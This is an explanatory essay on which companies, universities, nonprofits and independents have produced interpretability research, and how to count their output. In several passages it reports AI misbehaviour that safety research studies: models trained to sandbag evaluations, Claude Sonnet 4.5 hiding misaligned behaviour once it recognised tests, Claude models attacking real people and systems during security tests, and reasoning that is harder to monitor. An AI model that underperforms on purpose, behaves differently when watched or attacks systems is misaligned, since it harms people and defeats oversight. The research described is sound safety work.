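# Who has produced interpretability research, 2015 to 2026

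## What counts as interpretability research, and how its producers are counted

Interpretability research tries to explain what neural networks compute and why they produce the outputs they do. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, unlike an ordinary program, which follows instructions that a person wrote. Its builders choose the training method but not what the network learns, and the result is a very large collection of numbers that nobody can simply read. Modern work on this problem dates from roughly the mid-2010s and has come from university groups, AI companies, nonprofits, and independent researchers. Their motives vary. A hospital may need to know why a system flagged a scan, a safety researcher may suspect that a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, and some people are curious about how networks work.

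To say who has produced the most interpretability research, we have to decide which work belongs to the field and who gets credit when a paper has some thirty authors in eighteen organisations. Neither question has a settled answer, and either decision can change which group ranks first.

### Explaining an output, describing a computation

A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they normally stay fixed while people use it. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a given input, so they change with each new sentence or image. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and inspect, such as Meta's Llama-2. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, whether or not it has been released. Researchers who have a model's weights can run it and can record and alter its activations. Those who can use a model only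 through a company's website can do little more than send it questions and read the answers.

A saliency map is a common tool for explaining why a network labelled a photograph "dog". It measures, for each pixel, how much the network's score for "dog" would move if that pixel changed slightly. Colouring the influential pixels shows what the label depended on, and if they lie mostly in the grass, the network has relied on the wrong part of the image. The map explains an output, but, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it leaves open how the network represents those pixels and uses them from one layer to the next. Different methods of this type can also give quite different explanations of the same prediction.

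An explanation of an internal computation, by contrast, describes what specific parts of the network do. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and after the sequence A B A B A a good model predicts B. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses this example. The model contains attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads locate a previous A, and others work with them to pick up the token that followed it, B. Researchers call these induction heads. A sceptic can test the explanation by interfering with these heads and seeing whether the prediction fails.

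Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, use "explainability" for why a system gave an output and "interpretability" for how it works inside, though they concede that no definitions are universally accepted. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability" for both, which is more convenient for asking who does the work. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the older and wider literature on explaining automated decisions, much of it applied to medicine, finance and other fields. NLP interpretability is the mainly academic work on language models that researchers have published at natural language processing conferences since about 2016. The remaining branch, mechanistic interpretability, is harder to define.

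### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from saliency maps. The term first appeared publicly in 2020, in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings in use by 2024, two about the research and two about the people doing it.

The narrow technical meaning covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, at the level of its intermediate activations. The evidence usually comes from interventions. In activation patching, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe it, a researcher runs the model on an input it handles correctly and stores the activations, then runs it on a corrupted input that makes the answer wrong. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run with a few of the stored activations substituted in. If the right answer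 comes back, the substituted components probably matter for it. This definition excludes tests that look only at inputs and outputs, and studies that only observe which inputs go along with which activations. It includes university groups that ran interventions without ever using the word "mechanistic", and leaves out some people who use the word all the time. A few researchers want an even stricter standard, a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would fail it, because the account above does not explain how the model recognises A B A B A as a repeating pattern.

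Under the broad technical meaning, interpretability research is any research that describes a model's internals. This includes probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier on a model's activations to see whether it can recover some property, such as a word's part of speech. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Academic language researchers published many probing studies from 2016 onward, so counting these studies makes the list of producers longer and more academic.

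The narrow cultural meaning covers work from the community that grew up around the term. For their history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers by whether the lead authors had entered through the mechanistic community or the neighbouring AI alignment community, or had close ties to the interpretability circle around the ACL, the main association for computational linguistics. Sorting by community produces some odd results. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a paper known as ROME, but classed ROME as non-mechanistic. Under this meaning, company teams, safety nonprofits and forum writers presumably make up a large share of the producers, while a university group using the same methods may not be counted at all.

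The broad cultural meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" includes all interpretability research, particularly on language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe academics adopting the label partly because it had attracted students, funders and attention. Of the four meanings, this one gives the longest list of producers and is the least useful for distinguishing between them.

The narrow cultural meaning is the riskiest one to use when counting producers. Selecting papers by their authors' social circle partly determines which institutions the count will find. The technical meanings avoid this problem but are harder to apply, because somebody has to read each paper. Barez and colleagues require mechanistic work to engage with a model's internals and to make causal claims backed by intervention, which is close to the narrow technical meaning. They say that tracing behaviour back to training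 data meets neither requirement, but they give it a full chapter because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic work.

The number of search results for "mechanistic interpretability" reflects how papers are labelled more than how much research exists. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for the phrase in Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and found 23 items for 2024, compared with 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence". They note that many relevant papers never use the phrase, sometimes because their authors do not know that it applies to their work. They also note that such searches return unrelated papers, because biologists and physicists talk about mechanisms too. In the medical database PubMed, most of the results concerned medicine, including a study that combined machine learning with a model of brain tumours.

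### Companies, universities, nonprofits and independents

Most discussions of who does interpretability research divide producers into four kinds. A company is a for-profit firm of any size, from Google to a small startup. A university group consists of faculty, students and other researchers with academic posts. A nonprofit is a research organisation outside the universities that pays no profits to owners and often relies on grants. An independent researcher has no post at any of these and often works on a short grant or fellowship.

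Many people fit two of these descriptions, or none. *Mechanistic?* lists its co-author Sarah Wiegreffe under both the nonprofit Ai2 and the University of Washington. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists Fazl Barez under Oxford and the startup Martian, and Belinda Li under MIT and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Fellowships cause a different problem, because papers list MATS, a training programme that has brought many newcomers into the field since 2021, as if it were an employer. A fellow's work could reasonably be credited to the programme, to the fellow as an independent researcher, or to the supervising mentor's institution.

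The company category is very mixed, since a five-person startup has little in common with Google DeepMind except its legal form. The four-way scheme has no place for government institutes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of the AI field, gives government its own sector, with 12.4% of all AI publications in 2024. It has no category for independents, though, and its sector figures exclude publications with unknown affiliations, so they could easily miss a researcher who lists no institution.

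### Three counting rules and one paper

Once each author has a category, the next step is to decide how to assign credit for each paper. A lead-organisation count credits only the organisation judged to have led the paper. The usual shortcut is to use the first author's organisation, but Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, note that this fails in fields that list authors alphabetically. An any-affiliation count gives one full credit to every organisation with at least one author on the paper, so the credits add up to more than the number of papers. A fractional count divides one credit among the organisations in proportion to their share of the authors. Waltman and van Eck also split the share of an author with two affiliations, so on a five-author paper, where each author counts for 0.20, each of that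 author's organisations receives 0.10.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a good test because its 29 authors resemble a cross-section of the field. Thirteen were at nonprofits, with six at Apollo Research, an AI safety group, and the rest at smaller organizations such as EleutherAI and FAR AI. Nine were at universities, including three at MIT. Seven were at companies, with three at Anthropic, two at Google DeepMind and two at startups.

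Apollo is clearly the lead organisation for *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The first two authors were at Apollo, and the announcement describes the review as Apollo's synthesis of the authors' views, written on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences. Counting it by lead organisation therefore credits only a nonprofit, while counting it by any affiliation credits all three sectors equally.

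| Counting rule | Nonprofits | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead organisation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any affiliation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Fractional, with Apollo as a company | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

The last row is included because Apollo Research announced in January 2026, after the paper was published, that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). Classifying the paper by Apollo's current status moves six authors from nonprofit to company, which exactly swaps the two shares, and also moves the lead-organisation credit to a company. Using each organisation's status on the date of publication avoids this, but requires looking up that status.

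Smaller judgement calls shift the result by about 0.03 per author. According to a note on the paper, Jeff Wu, listed under Anthropic, did the work before joining the company. Joseph Miller, listed under MATS, could count as an independent. Nandi Schoots has posts at King's College London and Imperial College London, but both are universities, so the sector totals stay the same.

Fractional counting can give equal weight to each author or to each organisation. With 18 organisations on the paper, by its authors' count, Apollo gets 6/29 of the credit (0.21) when weighting by author and 1/18 (0.06) when weighting by organisation. Waltman and van Eck generally prefer to weight by author, because if nine of ten authors come from one organisation, it probably did more than half the work. That seems right as a default, though it still gives the same credit to the person who wrote most of the text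 and the person who commented on one section.

The counting rules differ most when an organisation contributes one person to a large team. *Understanding AI from the Inside* has 27 authors, and its only link to Anthropic is Li's joint appointment. Anthropic gets a full paper under an any-affiliation count, but only half of one author's share, about 0.02, under a fractional count. A company whose staff often advise outside projects will therefore look large under an any-affiliation count and small under a fractional one, and it may not appear at all in a lead-organisation count. The Nature Index, a database of articles in selected science journals, publishes both an any-affiliation "Count" and a fractional "Share". According to its *Frequently asked questions*, a Count far above the Share indicates heavy reliance on outside collaborators. Gauffriau and Larsen found in *Counting methods are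 decisive for rankings based on publication and citation studies* that the choice of rule determines how countries rank, and nothing suggests that companies and universities would be different.

### What a count of papers leaves out

All three rules start from a list of papers, and a lot of interpretability research is missing from such lists. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most work in the mechanistic community circulated through blogs, forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, Discord and Slack channels, or invitation-only workshops. Some members of the alignment community argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the same reason for the few results in their database searches. One widely used technique, the logit lens, which reads off a model's provisional prediction at each layer,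 was introduced in 2020 by someone writing as "nostalgebraist", so a count by affiliation could not assign it to an institution.

A count restricted to peer-reviewed venues undercounts a leading company as well as amateurs, because Anthropic has released much of its best-known interpretability work as web articles in its own series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. A count of conference papers would also miss *Open Problems*, which Sharkey and colleagues published in a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Barez and colleagues deal with the problem in their survey by citing blog posts, preprints and technical reports alongside reviewed papers and colouring the two groups differently. They add that the unreviewed group is not necessarily of lower quality.

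A tally of papers also omits code and trained tools unless someone writes a paper about them. In 2024, for example, Nora Belrose announced in a tweet that EleutherAI was releasing sparse autoencoders for every layer of the open-weight model Llama 3 8B. These are small networks trained to break a model's activations into many rarely active parts that people can try to label. Other researchers could build on them immediately.

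Unpublished company research is the hardest gap to measure. A company can study the internals of its own frontier models and choose not to disclose the results. A count of papers therefore gives a minimum for company research, and outsiders can't tell how far the true amount exceeds it.

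## Who entered the field and when

Interpretability research on language models began before AI companies and safety nonprofits took it up in earnest, around 2021 or 2022. According to papers and participants' own accounts, universities and Google did most of the early published work, and the people who now share the label "mechanistic" entered the field separately and had little contact with one another for several years. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their history of language-model research only then, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, so newcomers could easily conclude that the companies and nonprofits started it.

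Some interpretability work is much older. Barez and colleagues cite work from 1986 in which Geoffrey Hinton, then at Carnegie Mellon, showed that units inside a small network had learned features a person could recognise. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman, at the University of California, San Diego, tracked how a network's internal state changed as it processed a sentence word by word. But these networks were tiny, and the modern field began only when networks became good at labelling photographs.

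### Image models and *Distill*

In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University published pictures of what activated the layers of AlexNet, the image network that had made deep learning famous two years earlier. The early layers detected edges, and the deeper ones more complicated patterns. At about the same time Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford applied saliency maps to the same kind of network.

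Two methods from the University of Washington probably spread furthest outside machine learning. One of them, LIME (2016), by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, explains one prediction at a time. The program makes many altered copies of an input, such as a photograph with different patches hidden, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights indicate which patches mattered to the prediction.

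SHAP (2017), by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory. Suppose a loan applicant's score rises by 10 points when the model is given only the applicant's income, by 20 when it is given only their savings, and by 50 when it is given both. Income adds 10 points on its own and 30 when added after savings, so its share is the average, 20, and savings gets the remaining 30. Neither LIME nor SHAP needs the model's weights, so a bank or hospital can use them on a system it bought, which presumably helped both methods spread to finance and medicine.

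Other groups studied activity inside the network. For Network Dissection (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT collected images in which people had marked the regions showing concepts such as a lamp, a dog or a striped texture. They compared those regions with the parts of each image where a given unit was most active. If the overlap was large enough, they called the unit a detector for that concept. Google's TCAV (2018), led by Been Kim, lets the user choose the concept. To test whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", the user supplies striped pictures and random ones, and the method finds the direction in activation space that separates them. It then measures how often a small change in that direction raises the score for "zebra".

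Google was the most active company in this period. Its researchers published two well-known refinements of saliency maps in 2017, and a mostly Google team published one of the most damaging tests of such maps in 2018. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights, which destroyed what it had learned. Some methods still produced nearly the same map, so their maps could not have been explaining much about the network.

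Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google also launched *Distill* in 2017, an online, peer-reviewed journal. Its interactive figures suited interpretability work that consists largely of looking at images. That year Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in it. Their method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a chosen neuron more active, until the image shows what the neuron responds to. *Distill* stopped taking new work in July 2021, when its volunteer editors said they were burned out.

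### Language researchers build their own field

Research on language models developed separately and was more academic. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues at Stanford found single neurons in a text-predicting network that kept track of quotation marks and of position in a line. The next year Tal Linzen and Emmanuel Dupoux in Paris, with Yoav Goldberg at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, tested whether such networks learn grammar. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys" and not the nearer "cabinet", so a network that consistently gets this right must be tracking more than the last noun.

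Much of the work that followed was probing, which Barez and colleagues say flourished between 2016 and 2019. Researchers soon found problems with it. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, some probes appeared to recover more information from random vectors than from trained ones, which suggested that the probes themselves were doing the learning. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang at Stanford proposed training the same probe on meaningless labels as a check. If it scores almost as well on those, the original result is weak evidence about the model.

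A second argument, over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, began after Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and BERT, a model based on it, in 2018. Attention weights show how much a model draws on each earlier or surrounding word. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace at Northeastern University argued in 2019 that quite different weights could often give the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter, then at Georgia Tech, replied that this did not make the weights useless, and that whether they explained a prediction depended on what one wanted from an explanation.

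Linzen, Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi organised the first BlackboxNLP workshop for these researchers in 2018, and it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. In 2020 the ACL gave "Interpretability and Analysis" its own track at the main conference. Many of these researchers had struggled to find an audience before, and the workshop and track raised their standing.

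Companies also took part. In 2017, OpenAI described a neuron that tracked the sentiment of product reviews, and Google staff later co-wrote an influential study of where BERT handles different parts of grammar. Still, university groups organised the BlackboxNLP workshop and wrote most of the early papers, but few researchers elsewhere in machine learning read them. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Someone entering interpretability from general machine learning in 2020 could have been unaware that BlackboxNLP existed.

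### The Circuits thread

Olah moved from Google to OpenAI, where a team published the Circuits thread in *Distill* from March 2020 to April 2021. Its articles treated the neurons of an image network as features and the weights between them as a wiring diagram. For example, a neuron that detects cars takes input from earlier neurons that detect windows and wheels, and the weights make it respond more strongly when the windows are above the wheels. Understanding these weights explains how the network recognises a car, which a saliency map does not.

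Some neurons responded to unrelated things. One famous example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls finding a related case with Olah in 2019, in which a car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. The team read this as superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. If superposition is common, studying neurons one by one will not work, and researchers first need a way to separate the concepts. The idea shaped company research for years, including the later investment in sparse autoencoders. According to Cammarata, this was the only such circuit the team published and the only one Cammarata ever saw.

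### Anthropic and induction heads

Several Circuits researchers, including Olah, left OpenAI for Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Their new series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, covered language models instead of image models. Its first major paper, by Nelson Elhage and colleagues in December 2021, gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability and compared it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

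The paper's best-known discovery was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns such as A B A B A. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next position. In a text containing "Harry Potter", the position of "Potter" therefore also carries the information that "Harry" came before it. When "Harry" appears again, the induction head can use that information to find "Potter". A standard one-layer model cannot have this mechanism because it needs heads in two different layers.

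Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed this up in 2022 by asking whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to predict text better the more of it the model has read. They measured in-context learning by comparing how well models predicted the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. In models with at least two layers, it improved abruptly early in training, during the same short period when induction heads formed. One-layer models showed no such jump until the team changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. Disabling the heads in small trained models made in-context learning worse.

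"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives good causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models, but describes most of its evidence for larger models as correlational. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are quick to spot rediscoveries, count this work as new. Earlier academic studies had described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour, whereas the Anthropic papers explained how pairs of heads work together.

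OpenAI continued with a smaller effort. In 2023 Cammarata, Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 read text that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and write an explanation of the neuron. They scored the explanation by how closely GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity on other text using only that explanation. Cammarata writes that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

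DeepMind's early interpretability work was on games. In 2021 its researchers, with colleagues at Google Brain, probed the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that human players use. After Google merged the two laboratories into Google DeepMind in 2023, a team there examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, answers multiple-choice questions. The team found attention heads that carried the letter of the right answer to the end of the prompt, but could only partly explain how those heads identified it. Neel Nanda, who had co-written the early Anthropic papers, came to lead Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

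### Nonprofits and university groups

Most of the nonprofits that do interpretability research began within a few years of one another, usually out of concern about the risks of advanced AI.

| Organisation | Began | Examples of its interpretability work |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 2020, as a volunteer collective | Pythia, a family of open-weight models with copies saved throughout training |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | A circuit for choosing the right name in GPT-2 |
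| FAR AI | 2022 | Automated circuit discovery, with university and independent co-authors |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Methods that break a network's weights, not its activations, into simpler parts |
| Timaeus | 2023 | Developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms during training |
| Transluce | 2024 | Automatic descriptions of neurons |

The nonprofits' first major result was Redwood's circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2022. They found 26 attention heads that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name. This was probably the most complete account of a natural behaviour in a language model at the time. By late 2023 Redwood had moved mainly to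 ways of controlling models that might be untrustworthy, and its researcher Ryan Greenblatt was among those publicly questioning how useful mechanistic interpretability would be for safety.

University groups stayed active as these organisations arrived. Bau moved from MIT to Northeastern and turned from images to language. In 2022 he worked with Kevin Meng and Alex Andonian at MIT and Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion on ROME, a method for finding where a model stores a fact and changing it. At Tel Aviv University, Mor Geva and colleagues had argued in 2021 that a transformer's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its weights, work like a memory that links patterns in the text to predictions. Kenneth Li at Harvard, with co-authors at MIT and Northeastern, trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board. The researchers could still read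 the positions of the pieces from the model's activations, and when they altered those activations, its moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board.

The field grew quickly, although nobody has an exact figure. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours* in 2025, described growth from "a handful of researchers five years ago to hundreds today". His estimate covers the mechanistic community and would be too low for interpretability as a whole, since BlackboxNLP alone had already drawn large audiences well before then.

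### A dispute about who was first

The mechanistic community had developed its methods for image networks, where tracing circuits was a real departure from the usual saliency maps. When it moved to language models in 2021, academics had already been working on interpreting them for five years. Many of the newcomers had no background in language research, and some had none in machine learning. They often joined the field because they believed that AI might threaten human survival and that understanding models would reduce the danger.

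Around 2023, newcomers began submitting to academic conferences, and academics complained on social media that the newcomers were ignoring earlier work. Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper did not engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Other critics said that particular results were not new.

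The complaints had merit. Saphra and Wiegreffe list language papers from 2018 onward that used sparse codes, years before sparse autoencoders became fashionable, and many earlier studies that tied single neurons to grammar or sentiment. Researchers also revived old arguments, such as whether a pattern that correlates with behaviour helps cause it. Belinkov was objecting to a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that proposed "representation engineering" as an alternative to studying neurons and circuits. Hendrycks has long criticised mechanistic interpretability, so the quarrel was at least partly between academics and the AI safety community in general, rather than over any one method.

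The newcomers had been publishing openly on forums, and when academics did not take part, some concluded that academics were not interested, though many academics did not know the forums existed. Not everyone in the alignment community shared the reluctance to publish, and some wanted closer contact with universities. The newer work reported attention patterns much as earlier papers had, but more often checked them by intervening in the model.

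The ACL also restricted authors from posting preprints while a paper was under review, which was a practical obstacle for a community used to sharing results within days. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers had begun submitting to general machine-learning conferences but had not made the same effort with natural language processing venues. The ACL changed its preprint policy in 2024.

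Nanda's own defence of a separate identity was less persuasive. In a 2022 guide, he wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste, which is hard for an outsider to check. The fullest account of the dispute comes from Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both belong to the academic side. But they discussed it with Nanda and Olah before publishing, and credit the newcomers with much of the field's popularity.

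Relations have since improved. BlackboxNLP had already tried to mend them with the 2023 panel, to which it invited mechanistic researchers to discuss the divide. In 2024 Nanda organised a workshop at ICML with Geva, Max Tegmark of MIT and others, and Bau and Tegmark helped start a regular New England meeting. Some mechanistic researchers adopted tools from linguistics, and academics had already adopted the newcomers' label.

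By November 2026, Saphra, Geva and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had all co-authored Barez and colleagues' survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Its history section treats the language and image traditions as parts of one field. Publication habits have changed more slowly, and mechanistic researchers have tended to set up their own workshops at machine-learning conferences instead of joining BlackboxNLP.

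### Startups and government institutes

For most of this period, companies did interpretability research alongside their main business. Goodfire, founded in San Francisco in 2024, made interpretability its main business. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box and aims for frontier systems designed so that people can understand them. Smaller companies such as Leap Laboratories and Martian also work on interpretability. There is a commercial reason for this work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that some high-stakes users, for instance in finance, avoid AI because nobody can fully set limits on what it will do, and a few mistakes could be very damaging.

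Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, thinks the OpenAI team misinterpreted the car and dog neurons. Nothing later in the network extracts the car information from the dog neurons, so there is no sign that the network was storing it there. Cammarata retrained the same image network, InceptionV1, with ordinary improvements to its architecture. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer made sense, compared with almost none in the original.

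According to Cammarata, language models look similar. A preliminary audit of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B found that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The 90% figure is far higher than the 1.7% from 2023, but the two come from different models, tools and standards. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If the hypothesis holds up, several company teams spent years trying to separate functions that were much less mixed together than they thought.

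Few governments entered the field, and those that did entered late. The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. One group there tests models using their internals. Joseph Bloom, whom Sharkey and colleagues listed under the nonprofit Decode Research in January 2025, was working at the institute by the end of that year. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Bloom, Jordan Taylor and colleagues from the institute and elsewhere trained some models to do badly on tests on purpose and asked a second team to find them. That team could use the models' answers, their activations or further training, but still could not reliably tell which models were underperforming. Unlike the other producers, the institute has the job of checking other people's models, so it has little reason to care whether a method is elegant.

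### Google DeepMind turns pragmatic

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting instead from a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI. The researcher then picks a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that should track progress on the real problem. The researcher tries the simplest methods first and uses more complicated ones only if they do better.

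The team gave two kinds of reasons. First, models had become more interesting because they now showed behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as scheming or recognising tests. Second, progress towards full understanding had been disappointing, including the team's own. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away. Experiments that remove one component of a network are hard to interpret, because other components may take over its work. Models that use tools over many steps added further complications.

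Work on sparse autoencoders changed the team's mind. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly improving how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activations with few active parts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda doubts that he learned much in the first half of that year. The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but the classifier mostly did not. Autoencoders were good for finding explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

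The team took its example of success from a competitor, Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had fallen to zero because the model had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic took two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and computed the difference between the activations they produced. Subtracting that difference while the model ran made it less aware of being tested, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. This did not require a complete understanding of the model. The result depends on the subtraction having changed only the model's awareness of the test, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling out side effects is a central difficulty in such work.

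One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision* objected that important discoveries seldom begin with a plan for their use, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have supplied one. Others replied that most progress is incremental. Hendrycks thanked Nanda for changing course publicly, but thought the outcome had been foreseeable for years and blamed the community's deference to Olah. Google DeepMind had said that the next researcher to join would probably do more good on practical problems, not that ambitious work should stop.

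The change also makes it harder to count who produces interpretability research. The team says its new programme is no longer mechanistic interpretability. The programme now includes reading a model's written reasoning and carefully editing prompts, which the narrow technical definition excludes. A count based on that definition could show the team shrinking even if the same people were working just as hard.

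### Anthropic follows a year later

Anthropic shifted towards applied work more gradually. It describes its early work as mapping the internal mechanisms of models, and says it now increasingly applies its methods to real models to find out why they behave as they do. One recent project trained Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that the team had long put most of its effort into breaking networks down into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it had moved substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with broader studies of how models think.

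Lindsey's main reason is that people who work on safety now need the results. They usually monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, and this method may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, somebody has to look at the activations. The team has also spent much time investigating incidents, including cases in which Claude models attacked real people and systems during security tests. Investigators often need to know what the model thought its situation was, and its own later account may not be trustworthy.

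The two companies arrived at similar priorities but emphasised different reasons. Google DeepMind wrote at length about disappointment with the old programme, while Lindsey put the demands of current safety work first. These are the teams' own explanations, and teams are unlikely to dwell on commercial pressure or internal disagreement in a public statement of priorities.

### What OpenAI's team does now

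OpenAI's position is harder to establish. The last clear public evidence dates from late 2025, when the company was still pursuing detailed understanding by an unusual method. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes training models to be easier to interpret from the start. The researchers force nearly all of a small model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then remove whatever the model does not need for a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit can be small enough for a person to follow from beginning to end. OpenAI called the approach "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledged a long path from these small models to its most powerful ones.

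Leo Gao, who worked on the project, defended the approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, shortly after Google DeepMind's announcement. Gao argued that researchers were finding circuits that were simpler and more faithful to the model, and that real understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on. This was Gao's personal view, not company policy. OpenAI was also doing applied work. In 2025 its researchers used sparse autoencoders to find a "toxic persona" feature in models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice.

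The best clue for 2026 is indirect. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. This would fit with OpenAI still hoping to read networks neuron by neuron, but it could equally mean that OpenAI wanted to buy expertise it no longer had enough of. The talks are better evidence of Altman's interests than of what OpenAI's own interpretability researchers were doing in December 2026.

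## What counts of conference papers show

Announcements and participants' recollections mostly concern well-known teams, and probably leave out a doctoral student who writes two interpretability papers and then changes subject. Counts of conference papers include more of these people, because machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which release full lists of accepted papers. The counts suggest that company researchers appear on many papers that somebody else led, and that most of the recent growth has come from people outside the specialist AI safety organisations.

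### 55,794 papers at three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post by the AI Safety Research Tracker project, gives the most detailed count of organisations. It covers all 55,794 main-conference papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 to 2026. It excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The project used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and XAI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The project then assigned each AI safety paper to one of 17 topics.

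The safety class contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total. Its share grew from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 1.5% in 2023 (101 of 6,619) and 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979). Interpretability was the largest safety topic overall, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (training models to behave as intended), with 457, and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model), with 298. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. This fits participants' accounts that mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences at about that time.

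The count of 657 is probably well below the number of interpretability papers at these conferences. XAI had its own class in the first step, so a paper on better saliency maps for medical scans would most likely have gone there and not been sorted into a safety topic. The team describes the boundary between the classes as inherently fuzzy and has published the model's reasoning for each safety paper. Because XAI research is largely academic, leaving it out probably makes companies and safety nonprofits look more important than they would in a count of all interpretability research.

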